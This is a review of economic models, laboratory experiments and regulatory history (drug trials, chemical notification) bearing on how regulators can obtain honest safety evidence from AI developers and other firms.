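A developer that must pay for all harm will choose the 20% test itself if it shares the regulator's estimate of the risk. But a developer that sees only a 3% chance of harm expects to pay 0.6 per user, less than the 1 it earns, so it releases the system to everyone. Raising damages from 20 per user to about 69 would make this developer choose the 20% test. The developer that shares the regulator's estimate would then test on only 0.6% of the population, and society would probably learn nothing. The regulator doesn't know which developer it is dealing with, so it cannot set damages at a level that suits both.

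The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, adjusted for each developer's beliefs. But more optimistic developers would pay more, so all of them would claim to be pessimistic. With a single tax rate, the regulator can still get the final release decision right by taxing away all the revenue from a system it considers harmful, but it cannot make every developer choose the right size of test.

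Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator limits the test to 20% of the population, then decides on general release after seeing the result. Both developers want at least that many users, so both use the whole allowance, and the regulator doesn't need to know what either believes. If the system is safe enough to begin with, the regulator permits general release without the test. Guerreiro and colleagues regard Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to Claude Mythos as a voluntary version of the first stage.

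This model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer puts the risk at 3% because it has better evidence, the limit delays a system whose general release would, by the developer's estimate, be worth 0.4 per user in each period. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment. Their two-stage rule mainly addresses honest disagreement, and the test produces information that neither side had before.

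The rule also depends on being able to reverse a release. If that is impossible, the test results come too late to help, and the regulator should permit only systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. In the example, that means refusing the system.

### A limit on research

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a developer that learns more than the regulator as its research proceeds. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Research is irreversible because people cannot unlearn how to build something. The regulator sets charges that depend on how far the research goes, and looks for the schedule of charges with the best worst-case result across all possible learning processes.

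The optimal rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no extra charge as the research advances, and a hard limit on how far the research can go. The limit is needed because a developer can be confident enough to continue when its confidence is still too low for society to want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this level of confidence weak optimism.

Suppose a technology is 80% likely to be safe. Taking research to level *l* is worth *l* to both society and the developer if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, society loses *l*² and the developer loses only a quarter of that. Society's expected value is 0.8*l* − 0.2*l*², which is highest at level 2, but the developer would choose level 8.

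Now suppose the developer privately receives early evidence. Two times in three, its confidence rises to 90%, and otherwise it falls to 60%. The developer would then go to level 18 at 90% confidence and level 3 at 60%. With the same information, society would stop at levels 4.5 and 0.75, respectively.

| Rule | Does the developer learn? | Society's average result |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No | −6.4 |
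| No limit | Yes | −11.4 |
| Limit at level 2 | Either | 0.8 |

Learning makes the unregulated result worse, because good news encourages the developer to go much too far. This weakens the argument that developers can manage new risks by proceeding and learning from experience. Developers become more confident when no accident occurs, but if accidents are rare but very large, that confidence may rest on little evidence.

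If the developer's confidence is really 90%, society would gain about 0.6 from raising the limit from 2 to 4.5. But a developer whose confidence had fallen to 60% would also ask for a higher limit, to reach level 3. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator cannot reliably tell these cases apart with any schedule of charges if it has to guard against every way the developer might learn.

Below the limit, the developer faces no extra charge, so it still responds to bad news. If its confidence fell to 40%, it would stop at about level 1.3, and society would want to stop even earlier. Society therefore agrees whenever the developer stops before the limit. A charge for each further step could make the developer stop when society would want it to continue.

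The fixed fee doesn't affect how far a participating developer goes. In the 2024 version, the regulator values the money it collects, so it chooses the limit that maximises the combined payoff of society and the developer. In the example, the limit is 3.2 and the fee is about 2. In a 2025 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo count only the effects of the technology and drop the fee. The limit is then level 2, where the regulator would stop if it controlled the research itself.

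The regulator can change the limit as it learns. If its own evidence raised its confidence to 90% and it expected to learn nothing more, it would move the limit to 4.5. It should not move the limit in response to the developer's claims. A regulator with its own experts can therefore permit more research when the evidence is good and stop it sooner when the evidence is bad.

The limit in the 2025 version does not rely on commitment, unlike several rules in the previous section. If a developer paused its research in the hope of getting better terms, the regulator would infer that the developer had bad news and would have no reason to offer them.

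For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the level of research could be measured by the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, so a fixed limit would permit increasingly capable models. The regulator would also have to detect unreported training runs. The rule also gives up some gains to guard against the worst case. A regulator with a reliable estimate of what developers were likely to learn might do better with a more complicated tax, but the right tax would be very sensitive to errors in that estimate.

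### Waiting for evidence or learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that society should adopt a risky new technology slowly at first, and faster as it learns about the risks. If the potential damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology too quickly. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually doesn't fully correct this.

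Gans objects that this conclusion depends on how society learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by use, in which wider adoption makes any harm more likely to be detected. If society learns by use, adopting the technology provides information as well as benefits, and nobody learns about harms by waiting.

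Suppose a technology provides a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 5 in each. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. Full adoption reveals any damage by the end of the first period.

| Policy in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, then withdraw if there is damage | 0.13 |
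| Wait for lab tests that detect 50% of harmful technologies | 0.09 |
| Wait for lab tests that detect 80% of harmful technologies | 0.41 |
| Adopt everywhere, with no way to withdraw | −0.95 |

Full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but the information it produces makes up for the loss. Waiting becomes better if lab tests can detect more than about 54% of harmful technologies. Gans thinks lab tests are least reliable when the harm depends on how people respond, such as when students lose motivation because AI can do their assignments.

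If society cannot reverse adoption, it should not adopt this technology at all in the first period. With a 15% chance of damage, it should adopt the technology for about 73% of uses at first and wait for evidence before expanding adoption. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason for caution even when society has to use a technology to learn about it.

Callander argues that reversibility depends partly on politics. While regulators wait to learn from use, the industry gains money, employees and public support, which it can use to block new rules. Regulators may therefore lack the power to act once they know what to do. He cites the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle. His argument is informal, but it could affect when Gans's policy is justified. In the example above, adopting everywhere is worthwhile only if there is at least an 88%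 chance that the government can still withdraw a harmful technology.

Early companies may also lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Callander expects later entrants to copy the leaders' approach so that such standards cannot exclude them. Other approaches, including safer ones, would then go unexplored. He suggests giving authority to an independent agency before the industry becomes too powerful, though the industry might capture the agency too. Another option is to keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with many jobs or strong public support. Both proposals would let the industry grow while preserving the government's ability to intervene.

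Learning by use is less helpful when a model is dangerous before release, because the model has no customers yet and lab tests may themselves cause the harm. Developers can still learn from limited internal use, but regulators benefit only if they receive the results.

### When the harm exceeds what a developer can pay

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability often works better than advance restrictions. In his model, scientists choose between two technological paths. Either path may prove harmful, and society can find out only by using the technology.

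Suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's value, while the possible harm is 15. After one advance, a technology that proves harmful is worth −5, so society should abandon it. After two advances, it is worth 5, so society should keep it despite the harm. More research into the leading technology can therefore act as insurance, which society would lose if that research were banned. Liability lets developers choose whether to do that research, and makes them consider the chance of harm when they decide.

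This argument is weaker for AI if harm grows with capability. If a second advance raised the possible harm from 15 to 30, continuing would make matters worse. The argument also requires that developers can pay for the harm they cause.

In the opening illustration, suppose the developer earns 1 from a safe project and can run the perfect release check itself. If it can pay for all harm, it will start the research only when *r* is below 0.45, as society would want. If it can pay at most 5, its expected profit from starting is at least 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so it will start even if all the damage would strike before release and society would expect to lose 1.1. Any developer with assets below 9 will start whatever *r* is, and raising the legal damages will not change that. Insurance could increase what a developer can pay, but Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to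 exclude AI-related liability from corporate policies.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, liability leads to poor decisions about both testing and release if damages are limited to the developer's revenue, even when everyone has the same beliefs about the risk. A tax charged in advance still produces the right final release decision but not the right amount of testing, while their two-stage rule produces both.

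A developer with limited assets also has less reason to investigate. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020), a firm can pay for evidence before deciding whether to launch a product. The firm has private information about the danger, and a court can penalise it only if harm occurs. Even the maximum penalty leads to too little investigation if the ratio of the harm to society's benefit is greater than the ratio of the maximum penalty to the firm's profit.

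Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing harm of 20, and a launch is worth 1 to both the firm and society. The firm can pay at most 5. It can also buy a test for 0.1 that passes 90% of safe products and 30% of dangerous ones.

| Firm's choice | Penalty if harm occurs | Firm's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without a test | 5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Launch only after a pass | 5 | 0.695 | 0.47 |
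| Launch only after a pass | 1 | 0.755 | 0.47 |

At the maximum penalty of 5, the firm skips a test that would greatly benefit society. The court cannot raise the penalty for an untested product, but if it lowers the penalty for a tested one to 1, the firm prefers to run the test. Poggi and Strulovici show that lowering penalties as the evidence gets stronger can produce more investigation than any fixed penalty. The firm doesn't have to report its private beliefs in advance, and firms that see more danger gather more evidence before they launch.

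Such a rule could encourage AI developers to document their safety tests, but victims would receive less compensation from careful developers. After an accident, a court would need to see the evidence and recognise whether a developer had repeated a weak test until it passed. Where the harm could be catastrophic, the developer would still decide whether to start the research, while facing only a small part of the loss.

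Koh and Sanguanmoo add that payments based on actual harm require society to find out whether the technology is harmful. For some dangers, society can find out only by letting research advance far enough to cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

### Who should investigate the harm

Investigation also takes staff and computing power that a developer could use for new models. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks. OpenAI didn't provide that share and later disbanded the team.

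In one model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. More investigation lowers the chance that the product succeeds. The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market, and it cares about consumers but not about the firm's profit. The side that can investigate at lower cost should do most of the investigating. That would be the regulator if diverting the firm's resources would badly damage innovation, and the firm if doing so would cause little damage and the regulator would find the harm hard to assess.

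Figueroa and colleagues use aerospace as an example of the first situation and digital platforms as an example of the second. When investigation is expensive for both sides, as in gene editing, they suggest that the two sides share it. Frontier AI looks most like gene editing, since experts are scarce and mostly work for developers, and safety tests compete with other research for computing power. But only the developer can investigate a model before showing it to anyone else.

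Good decisions by the regulator after release can discourage a firm from investigating harm early. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator permits the product unless someone proves that it is harmful, so an investigation could lead only to a fine for the firm. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm could avoid the ban by investigating, but the fine that leads the regulator to make efficient decisions takes all the firm's profit, so the firm still gains nothing.

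A government that wants the firm to investigate therefore has to accept some worse decisions later. If the expected harm is large, the government could cap the fine so that the firm keeps, say, 4 of a profit of 10. If the expected harm is smaller, it could let the regulator ban products without proof. The threat of a ban would give the firm a reason to produce evidence, but bans would sometimes keep a useful product off the market.

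Competition reduces how much each firm investigates, because a firm that moves resources away from development is more likely to lose the market. Total investigation can still rise. If a monopolist has a 30% chance of discovering the harm and each of three competitors has an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one competitor discovers it is 39%. Figueroa and colleagues find that total investigation is more likely to rise when luck strongly affects who wins, since a firm then loses less by diverting resources. In a race where a small lead is decisive, firms investigate less and leave more of the investigation to the regulator.

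For AI, the benefit of having several investigators depends on whether they are looking for the same danger. If one developer discovered that a training method was unsafe and shared the result, everyone could benefit. But a test of one developer's model may reveal little about a flaw in another's. If each developer tested less, more flaws could therefore go undiscovered, even if the total amount of testing rose.

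### Models of research and models of adoption

Most of these models deal with products that cause harm once people use them. They can show how a later rule affects the incentive to do research, but they leave out any danger from the research itself.

| Model | What it covers | Can research itself cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Immordino, Pagano and Polo | Investment in innovation under different rules | No |
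| *Regulation with Experimentation* | Testing, release and withdrawal | No |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Limited and general release | No |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Irreversible research or deployment | Yes |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Speed of adoption | No |
| Gans | Speed of adoption and choice of research path | No |
| Poggi and Strulovici | Investigation before launch | No |
| Figueroa and colleagues | Investigation before and after market entry | No |

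Adding a modest danger from research could reverse some of the results. In the example of the two-stage rule, a limited test was worth 0.20 per member of the population. If the research needed to build the system carried a larger expected loss than that, it would be better not to start. A loss of 0.20 is a tenth of the harm the regulator expects from one period of general use. The two-stage rule has no step at which the regulator could stop the research.

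A regulator could apply both the two-stage rule and Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit to the same model at different times. It could first limit the computing power used in training, and later the number of users in the first release. Evidence for raising the computing limit has to come from the research itself, so the regulator would need its own access to the developer's confidential tests.

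## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and persuasion

In the economic models, a developer predicts what its regulator will infer from each message, and the regulator draws the correct inference. Real people may be more honest or more gullible. To test this, experimenters give a sender information that a receiver needs, and pay both according to what the receiver decides. Most participants are students.

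### More honesty than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. The sender learned which of five possible facts was true and could send any message about it. Cai and Wang varied the conflict of interest, from one so small that complete honesty was an equilibrium to one so large that theory predicted uninformative messages. As the conflict grew, senders revealed less and receivers relied less on their messages, as the model predicts. But senders consistently revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Average earnings were still very close to the prediction.

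Other experimenters have found the same pattern. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025), Minozzi and Woon look back over 25 years of such experiments and find strong support for the effect of diverging interests, but almost none for the vague "low" and "high" reports that the model predicts. Participants tend to add something to the true number. In the earlier example, a developer whose run has a safety of 0.4 might report 0.55. This strategy is not an equilibrium, but it lets receivers learn more about the true number than the model predicts.

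Some of this honesty may come from confusion about a complicated game. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found excess honesty among Taiwanese participants, but behaviour came closer to the theory when they reduced the number of possible facts from five to three. Honesty can also decline with practice. Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran an experiment with two competing senders whose motives the receiver didn't know, and found that exaggeration increased over time until communication broke down.

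### Too little suspicion of silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, but could not fake it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. If unraveling worked fully, senders would show every number except 1.

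In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Guessing too high stops unraveling. If receivers guess 2.5 after silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, so the true average of the withheld numbers is 1.5. If receivers guessed 1.5, a sender with a 2 would show it. Senders were accurate, on average, about how receivers would guess, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses.

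Asking for more than one piece of information may increase disclosure. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more bad news, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if one was missing. Receivers were actually no more suspicious than with a single attribute, so the improvement might fade once senders noticed their mistake.

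Senders can still hide bad news under compulsory disclosure if they control how it is presented. In the experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (2018), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time. Most of this complexity benefited the senders, because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading the reports, even though they understood that senders used complexity to hide bad news. A developer could similarly obscure bad news in a report of several hundred pages and still meet a disclosure requirement.

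### One experiment for three kinds of model

Cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion models differ in whether the sender can lie and whether it can commit to a plan. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) designed a game that let them vary each separately. Their participants were 384 New York University undergraduates, who each played 25 rounds with randomly changing partners.

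The computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. Without any other information, the receiver should guess blue. If a red ball stands for a safe project and a red guess for approval, this is close to the earlier persuasion example, with a one-in-three chance of safety and an approval standard of 50%.

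Each round has three steps:

1. Before seeing the ball, the sender publishes a plan that sets how often it will send a red, blue or blank message for each colour.
2. The sender sees the ball and can secretly change the plan.
3. The computer generates a message from the original plan with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the changed one. The receiver sees the original plan and the message, then guesses.

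The fixed probability measures commitment. At 100%, the sender cannot depart from its plan, as in a persuasion model. At 20%, the sender can usually depart from it, so the game resembles cheap talk if senders can send any message. In half of the treatments, the software prevented false messages, so a sender could hide a ball's colour by sending a blank message but could not misstate it. With 20% commitment, this version resembles a disclosure model.

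Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information the messages conveyed, using the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages are useless, and 1 means they reveal everything. The results come from the last ten rounds.

| Messages | Commitment | Closest model | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
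| Can be false | 20% | Cheap talk | 0 | 0.00 |
| Can be false | 80% | – | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Can be false | 100% | Persuasion | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Cannot be false | 20% | Disclosure | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cannot be false | 80% | – | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Cannot be false | 100% | Persuasion | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, commitment has opposite effects in the two halves of the table. It makes messages believable when senders can lie, but lets senders hide good news when they cannot. Without commitment, a sender who has seen a red ball wants to show it, so a blank message suggests blue. A sender who can commit beforehand does better to send a blank message for every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that a blank message is just convincing enough as a sign of red. For a developer, the equivalent would be a reporting policy, fixed before testing, that keeps even some good results private.

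The first row qualifies the evidence on excess honesty. Senders in this treatment always wanted the same guess, like a developer that wants approval however dangerous its project is. Their messages would not have helped a rational receiver decide, but they shifted beliefs slightly, and the receivers who departed from rational behaviour all trusted too much.

At 100% commitment, preventing false messages should make no difference, yet senders who could not lie revealed far more (0.77 against 0.34). This seems to be mainly because many senders ignored their power to commit. In the 80% treatment where senders could lie, 30% of the observed strategies committed the sender to a red message for every ball, which does not persuade receivers. When lies were impossible, 33% revealed every red ball and used a blank message for the blue ones, which disclosed more than necessary. Fréchette and colleagues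 call this commitment blindness, though they cannot say whether it comes from misunderstanding the game or from wrong beliefs about receivers.

Senders also broke their promises when they could do so privately. At 80% commitment, when senders could lie, the published plans scored 0.43 on average and the secret revisions 0.02. A developer that can quietly alter a test protocol after publishing it has the same opportunity.

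Receivers responded to evidence, but unevenly. In a simpler version with 70 participants, Fréchette and colleagues looked at cases where red was at least 50% likely given the message, so a rational receiver would guess red. Receivers guessed red 62% of the time when the message was red but only 38% of the time when it was blue, so they were reacting partly to the label, which should not have mattered. Some receivers needed too much evidence and others too little, and only about a quarter were within five percentage points of the rational standard.

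Another version, with 72 participants, raised the approval standard. Receivers earned only 67 cents for a correct red guess and $2 for a correct blue one, so they needed to be at least 75% sure of red before guessing it. In theory, senders should respond with much more informative messages. To compare the two versions, Fréchette and colleagues took the average probability of red that a rational receiver would hold after a red ball and subtracted the average after a blue one. This difference should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.42. The stricter standard made messages more informative, but only by about a third as much as predicted. Some senders kept using plans that would have met the old standard but failed the new one. The experiment built the standard into the receivers' pay, so it does not show whether a regulator could keep to a standard that had become inconvenient.

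### Declaring a conflict of interest

A regulator might ask developers or their paid evaluators to declare what they gain from approval. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing such interests can make advice worse. Participants guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only from a distance, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, and others when the guesses were high.

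Advisers with the second incentive suggested an average of about $20 a jar when the incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed to the guessers. The guessers adjusted too little for the bias, and their average guess rose by about $1. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and expected the guessers to discount their advice.

The increase in exaggeration may depend on the setting. In a later experiment, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an advisor's interests neither hurt nor helped. Neither experiment supports replacing checks on the advice with a declaration of interests. An AI regulator already knows that a developer profits from approval, so declarations would be most informative from outside evaluators, whose financial ties are less obvious.

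### Buying AI systems with incomplete labels

In *When Life Gives You AI*, from January 2026, Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, a participant could answer alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

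With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones, so a low score always meant a bad system. With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the training data, which showed for certain which systems were good. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the experiment tested full disclosure only with nine bad systems.

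The middle columns of the table follow from the design. The last column shows how much partial disclosure raised earnings over ten decisions, when each correct answer paid 30 coins.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random choice | Accuracy of a random choice with a high score | Gain from partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

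Partial disclosure did not change how often participants used AI, but it helped them choose better systems when they did. When six systems were bad, it made using AI better than working alone rather than worse. When nine were bad, even a system with a high score was usually bad, so participants should have worked alone, but they still gave about a third of their decisions to AI. Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins when nine systems were bad, but participants handed over only 58% of decisions even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time.

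The experiment supports the claim that incomplete disclosure can help, but under conditions favourable to it. The researchers set the scores, and sellers could not withhold them, choose flattering benchmarks or train systems to do well on them. Prices were also fixed. Because the experiment tested how buyers use truthful labels, it cannot show what AI companies would disclose. Erlei and colleagues stress that partial disclosure with three bad systems produced about the same performance as full disclosure with nine. That comparison mixes the effect of the labels with that of having more good systems to choose from, so it doesn't show that partial labels are as good as full ones.

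### Applying the results to companies and regulators

Excess honesty is the least likely of these results to carry over to frontier AI developers. A student who lies in an experiment gains a dollar or two, while a developer may gain billions from approval, and its lawyers can review every statement before a regulator sees it. An engineer may still be reluctant to lie when an inspector asks a direct question, which is a reason to interview staff as well as read the company's submissions.

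A company that expects to return to the same regulator has a reputation to protect, but the two sides may also become too accommodating. Fréchette and colleagues changed participants' partners at random, partly because fixed pairs had learned to collude in experiments on two-firm markets, while random pairs had not. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a regulator that deals with the same few developers for years.

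Professional regulators are probably more suspicious of silence than student subjects are, but experience corrects too little suspicion only if they later learn what the silent party knew. A regulator that never finds out which results a developer withheld can't learn this way. It could instead adopt a written rule that a missing result counts as a failure, so that officials don't have to judge each silence separately. The rule would be fair only if developers were required to run the test.

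The advantage of verifiable evidence is more likely to hold outside the laboratory. The treatment with 20% commitment is the closest to a developer that can privately change its tests, and in that treatment theory and experiment both show a very large gap between messages that can be false and messages that cannot. At full commitment, the gap came mainly from senders' mistakes, which a well-advised company would probably learn to avoid.

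None of these experiments made senders pay for their information, so they do not show whether a duty to disclose would discourage developers from testing. They also leave out the careers and long business relationships that influence real inspections. A field trial of pollution auditors offers closer evidence on those influences.

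## Evidence from drugs, chemicals, pollution audits and pathogen research

In the disclosure experiments, senders reported their high numbers and withheld the low ones. Drug companies and researchers have often done the same with clinical trial results. Outsiders can measure how often because the FDA, the US drug regulator, holds results that were never published in a journal.

### What the drug regulator sees and doctors don't

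A company seeking approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, including the failures. Medical journals print only what someone submits. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used this difference to measure selective publication. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files and searched for an article about each one. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such cases, gives their results:

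| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have counted 48 successful trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successful trials out of 74, or 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did.

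Doctors could not have corrected for this by reducing every drug's reported effect by the same percentage, because the exaggeration varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the apparent effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published articles, and that of nefazodone was 41% smaller. Every fluoxetine trial was published, so the gap for that drug came from how the articles presented their results.

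The FDA knew about the failures when it approved these drugs, but the doctors who prescribed them mostly did not. Opening a regulator's files may not fully inform outsiders. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the FDA's reviews of six antidepressants under the Freedom of Information Act, but the material they received lacked key figures for nine trials that had failed to show a benefit. They found four of the nine on a drug company's website. If an AI developer reported confidentially to a regulator, customers and independent researchers would be as uninformed as the doctors were, unless someone had a duty to publish the report.

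Reporting has since improved. Researchers have had to register trials since 2005, and a 2007 US law requires them to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The articles agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs, counted the same way). They exaggerated the average effect half as much as the articles on the older drugs had.

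The new rules may not explain all of the improvement, since the newer trials were also about three times as large and covered only four drugs. The old pattern also continued in some cases. Vilazodone, which the FDA approved in 2011, had two positive trials and five negative ones, and journals published only the positive ones.

Registration also makes it harder to present a lucky result as a success. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is about 40%. If the researcher must name one main outcome in advance, the chance of a false success on that outcome is 5%.

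*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so without registration, researchers might have been able to report success in nearly half of them.

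Registration began for all these trials at about the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. Placebos were used in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones. They could not rule out that the drugs themselves had become worse, and approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. The trials were publicly funded, so companies are not the only ones that choose the best-looking outcome.

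A register of planned tests could also expose tests that AI developers hide, though AI tests are easier to hide than drug trials. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, while one employee can run many AI tests in an afternoon. The FDA also gets every result because companies need its approval. A regulator that can't withhold approval would need another way to penalize developers for leaving tests out.

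### New chemicals: a duty to notify without a duty to test

US chemical law long required companies to submit the evidence they had, but not to generate any. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, and include any test data it has. Until 2016, the company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA intervened.

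Most companies had no test data to hand over. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. According to the environmental group EDF, 67% had no test data of any kind, and more than 95% had no data on harm to wildlife and ecosystems.

The theory of mandatory disclosure predicts this when a regulator permits untested products by default. Time and expense could also explain it, since some tests took over a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In either case, companies do test when the law requires it. EDF noted that almost every other developed country required a minimum set of tests, and notices in the European Union came with test data.

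The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that production and exposure would be substantial. It often needed data from those same tests to find a risk. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

Instead of relying on tests, the EPA predicted a chemical's toxicity from that of chemicals with similar molecular structures. The accuracy of these predictions varied. In a 2001 study of one group of chemicals, they were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about algae growth in roughly a quarter of cases. The EPA believed that its methods leaned towards caution, but had only limited studies to support this. About 80% of notices never reached a full review.

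The notices also relied on the company's estimate of how much it would produce and for what uses, and the company generally did not have to correct the estimate if production later grew. A regulator that approves an AI training plan would have the same problem if the developer could later extend the run or give the model new tools without seeking approval again.

In about 95% of notices to the EPA, companies claimed that some of the material was confidential. The EPA generally could not share this material with state agencies, some of which wanted toxicity data to prepare for emergencies at factories. It could challenge unjustified confidentiality claims but lacked the staff to challenge many.

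### From notice to approval, and the delays that followed

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. A company may now make a new chemical only after the EPA has formally decided what risk it poses, whereas before the company could go ahead if the EPA did not act. Confidentiality claims made since the reform expire after ten years, and the first began to expire in 2026.

Reviews then became slow. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA typically finished less than 10% of reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. The agency receives about 500 notices and other applications a year, fewer than many regulators handle. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, review time depends partly on whether the company sends more information after applying, because the EPA may then have to redo its assessment. Some of the delay therefore comes from incomplete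 applications.

The agency also became stricter. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Richard Engler, a chemist representing an industry coalition, testified that ambiguous wording in the 2016 law had led the EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals. He said these included some that the EPA itself lists as safer ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year and that it could not improve without more resources (both testimonies reported in National Law Review, *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation*, 2026).

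Engler's account fits the economic model in which a regulator that bears none of the harm from delay demands too much evidence, but he spoke for companies that want a looser law. The evidence on investment is weaker still, because it is a politician's claim in support of a bill rather than a measurement. Senator Kevin Cramer said companies were delaying or abandoning safer chemicals in the United States and moving production to Europe and China, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Testing his claim would require comparing new chemicals in the United States with those in countries whose rules did not change in 2016, and allowing for differences in wages, energy prices and demand.

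Much of the 2026 debate was about the approval standard. The Senate draft would require a finding that a chemical "is not likely to" present an unreasonable risk, instead of a finding that it "will not present" one. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026), the House draft would let the EPA exempt a chemical from review if another developed country had approved it. It would also require the head of the agency to issue a personal statement on every late review.

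Congress postponed both. It extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees only until December 11, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). After the November elections, Aidala thought Congress might still renew the fees before the end of the year but would probably leave the rest of the law unchanged (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

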